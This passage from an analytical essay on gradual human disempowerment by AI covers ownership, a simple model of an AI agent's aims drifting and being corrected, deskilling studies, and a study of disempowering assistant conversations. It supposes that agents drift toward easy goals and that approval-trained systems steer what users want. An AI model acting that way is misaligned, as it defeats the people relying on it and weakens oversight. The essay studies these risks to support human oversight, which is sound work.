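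5. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to reverse. People without wages have less political influence, for example, and a government that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to restore their incomes.

If this is right, people's realized success could rise for years before it begins to fall, and by then they might have no way to stop it.

The participation that protects people in this argument is different from instrumental success. A bus driver who pays taxes gives the council a reason to keep residents happy, and the council may keep the library open partly for that reason, even though she has never done anything for the library. But Ruth could write every grant application by hand and still have no leverage over a council that gets all its revenue from data centres. The argument therefore shows at most that institutions must keep needing people for something, or that people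 must have some other leverage over them.

### Whether people could keep control without working

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people could have such a hold through ownership. They would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. Governments could also tax anything AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which films and songs succeed, even if AI systems made them all.

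The notes accept that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, but expect this to concentrate power in a few owners and officials rather than take it from everyone. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on what to do. The author guesses that if people solve the technical problem of aligning AI, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

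That wouldn't help Ruth much. If a few hundred people keep control, whether her goals are met depends on their favour, just as Pettit's subjects depend on the favour of their oil-rich ruler.

Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because it protects people only while a state enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody would pay for her work. Formal authority may not be enough to protect people either. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Earlier monarchs did notice that they were losing power, though, and Charles I went to war with Parliament over it and was beheaded. If monarchs are the precedent, people with formal power will probably see the threat and fight back.

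Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of fight. In them, each harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts them, whereas people have historically organized against new technologies, argued about what they meant and changed how societies used them. Jedlička also suggests that just expecting very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and by the fourth step of the argument the employer no longer needs them, so people who want to resist would do better to start while institutions still depend on them.

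Laws might protect people after that point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by penalizing a strong one for conflict. But the penalty has to stay large compared with what the strong party can produce, so one that deters an AI system now might be trivial to a far more productive system later. Laws that bound AI systems however productive they became would keep people safe, but somebody would have to enforce them, and people would then depend on the enforcer's aims. In one version of the model, AI systems can stay somewhat misaligned without harming people as long as human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, which looks hard to achieve.

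*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, because people are often selfish or incompetent, and AI systems that shared their aims might give them more effective control over events than they have now. Such control is close to Sen's effective freedom. Whether it would last depends on what happens if the systems' aims change.

### An invented model of drift

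Suppose Ruth has a 60 per cent chance of winning the library's yearly grant if she does the work herself, and a 95 per cent chance if her AI agent does it. After each year, there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent's aims drift away from hers, and once they do, it never meets her goal again. It might start applying for whatever is easiest to win, such as money to replace the library with a website. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of drift.

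In year *n*, the agent's chance of meeting her goal is

0.95 × 0.95^(*n* − 1).

The agent's chance of winning each year's grant starts at 95 per cent. By the tenth year, after nine chances to drift, it is 0.95 × 0.95^9, or about 59.9 per cent, just below the 60 per cent Ruth would manage alone. Because of its early successes, the agent can still expect to win more grants than Ruth over the first 20 years, 12.2 to her 12, and her expected total overtakes the agent's only in the twenty-first year. Someone who judged the agent by its record would therefore be satisfied with it for about a decade after it had become the worse choice.

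Now suppose somebody can correct the agent. Let *c* be the chance, in any year when it has drifted, that somebody notices and puts it right. In the long run drift and correction balance, so that

0.05 × (share of years with the right aims) = *c* × (share of years with the wrong ones).

The agent therefore has the right aims in a fraction *c*/(*c* + 0.05) of years, and wins the grant in 95 per cent of those years.

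| Yearly chance of correction | Agent's success in the tenth year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 65.9% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The agent beats Ruth's 60 per cent in the long run only if *c* is above about 8.6 per cent. Even slow correction is enough in this model, but Ruth must be able both to spot a drifted agent and to replace it. If she spots it 80 per cent of the time but can replace it only one time in ten, *c* is 8 per cent, and she would be better off doing the work herself. If she can replace it half the time, *c* is 40 per cent and the agent wins about 84 per cent of the grants.

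Oversight and power don't require Ruth to write the applications herself. She could read each one before it goes in, or the village could pay an auditor to do so, much as shareholders rely on auditors without running the factory. The model shows that somebody who shares her aims has to be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it.

It is harder for people to see whether their goals are being met when their agents employ other agents. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, measures a delegate's divergence as the gap between what it pursues and what is good for the person it acts for. In a chain of delegates, the last one's divergence is the sum of what each link adds. If Ruth's agent overrates websites by 2 points, and the agent it hires to write the application overrates them by 3 more, the application is off by 5 points, but Ruth may be able to check only her own agent.

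AI systems might also make the corrections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that moderate misalignment may not last, because people would have millions of very capable systems work on fixing it. In the model, that would raise *c* or lower the rate of drift. But an overseeing system that had drifted the same way as Ruth's agent would also approve of the website.

### Skills that fade

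Ruth can also take the work back. If she notices the drift immediately and is still as good at applications as before, her chance of getting the grant in the tenth year is about 82 per cent, and it never falls below 60. If years without practice have halved her own success rate to 30 per cent, her chance in the tenth year is 71 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 30.

There is some evidence that even experts get worse at working without AI after they start using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced a system that points out possible growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the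 three months before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

A drop of six percentage points in three months is large for experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign the periods at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of it. The doctors may also have become less watchful but no less skilled, in which case a few weeks of working without AI might reverse the drop.

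*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* describes a randomized trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 per cent of the time. The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, then, the AI group learned less without clearly saving any time.

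How people used the AI system seems to have mattered a good deal. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners anyway. The trial also covered only one library and one short session.

Two other studies show a similar pattern and have a similar weakness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study associates with AI use was correlated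 with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among recent users who reached one of those contests, a shift towards that style was correlated with better results where the rules banned AI. Perhaps the people who reach these contests are mostly those who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and records of AI use, which cover millions of people, don't show what those people learn.

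People can lose a skill and still get what they want. Hardly any sailors can now find their position by the stars, but with satellite navigation they reach port more reliably than before. Losing the skills needed to tell whether an AI system has gone wrong is more worrying. In the coding trial, the largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Someone who can't debug can't oversee an AI programmer, however much authority she has over it. In the model, her *c* falls along with her skill.

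This gives people a reason to keep doing some of the work, because it may be hard to learn to spot mistakes without having made a few. But practice is enough, and it needn't contribute to any result. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and a doctor could likewise stay skilled at finding growths by examining old recordings while an AI system found them in her patients. Not everyone has to practise, because a patient is safe if some doctors can still catch the system's errors and have the power to act on them.

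### Goals that change

So far, Ruth's goal has stayed the same and only the agent's aims have drifted. But her own aims could drift too, and relying on the agent might be the cause. Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person whose choices narrowed under a stream of recommendations. They worry that a system trained to win approval will look for solutions it can get people to accept, whether or not these are good for them. Being able to correct the agent wouldn't help Ruth then, because she wouldn't notice anything wrong.

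Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using language models to rate each conversation, because conversations rarely reveal what someone values. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user's regret.

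| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 0.076 per cent, a hundred million daily conversations would include 76,000 of them. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

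The middle row bears most directly on whether reliance changes what people want. Sharma and colleagues found potential for such a change but no sign that it had happened. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect a change only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted would have no complaint. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone for the months or years that such a change might take.

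In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Conversations in which users had taken on false beliefs did too, but those in which users had acted against their values did not, perhaps because users often expressed regret in them. This partly supports Mitelut and colleagues, since companies use people's preferences to train assistants. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. Moderate and severe cases did become more frequent in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

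The clearest harm was to people who let the assistant write their personal messages. Some sent these messages to partners, relatives or former partners and regretted it at once. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. They had wanted to tell someone what they felt, which is a participatory goal. People have long dictated love letters or copied a line from a poem and meant every word, so these users didn't have to compose every sentence themselves. But they did need to judge whether the message was what they wanted to say.

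Sharma and colleagues give a public example of the same failure. Someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time, so she asks an AI system to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. The comment misstates her position. Her values are intact, and she could have prevented the mistake by reading the draft. The failure is one of oversight, as it was with Ruth's website, and it gives her no reason to write the comment herself.

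The case for taking part is stronger when people don't yet know what they want. Ruth might begin a grant application meaning to keep the library as it is. While collecting figures, she talks to the volunteers and learns that most visitors come for company and a warm room. By the end, she wants longer opening hours and fewer shelves. If an agent had won the original grant in an afternoon, it would have met the goal she started with, but she would never have formed the new one. This would not lower her realized success, which depends only on the goals she has.

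Perrier holds that satisfying a preference is worth less to a person if somebody else induced it than if she formed it herself. If forming a goal takes some involvement in pursuing it, people who hand over everything will have fewer goals they formed themselves for anyone to meet. Of the mechanisms in this section, this one comes closest to showing that people need instrumental success, because Ruth helps to direct the work each time she revises the aim. She may not need much instrumental success, since the agent could interview the volunteers and bring her their answers, and an hour reading them might change her mind as much as a month of paperwork. But if she never looks at what the agent finds, it may spend years winning grants for a library she would no longer have chosen.
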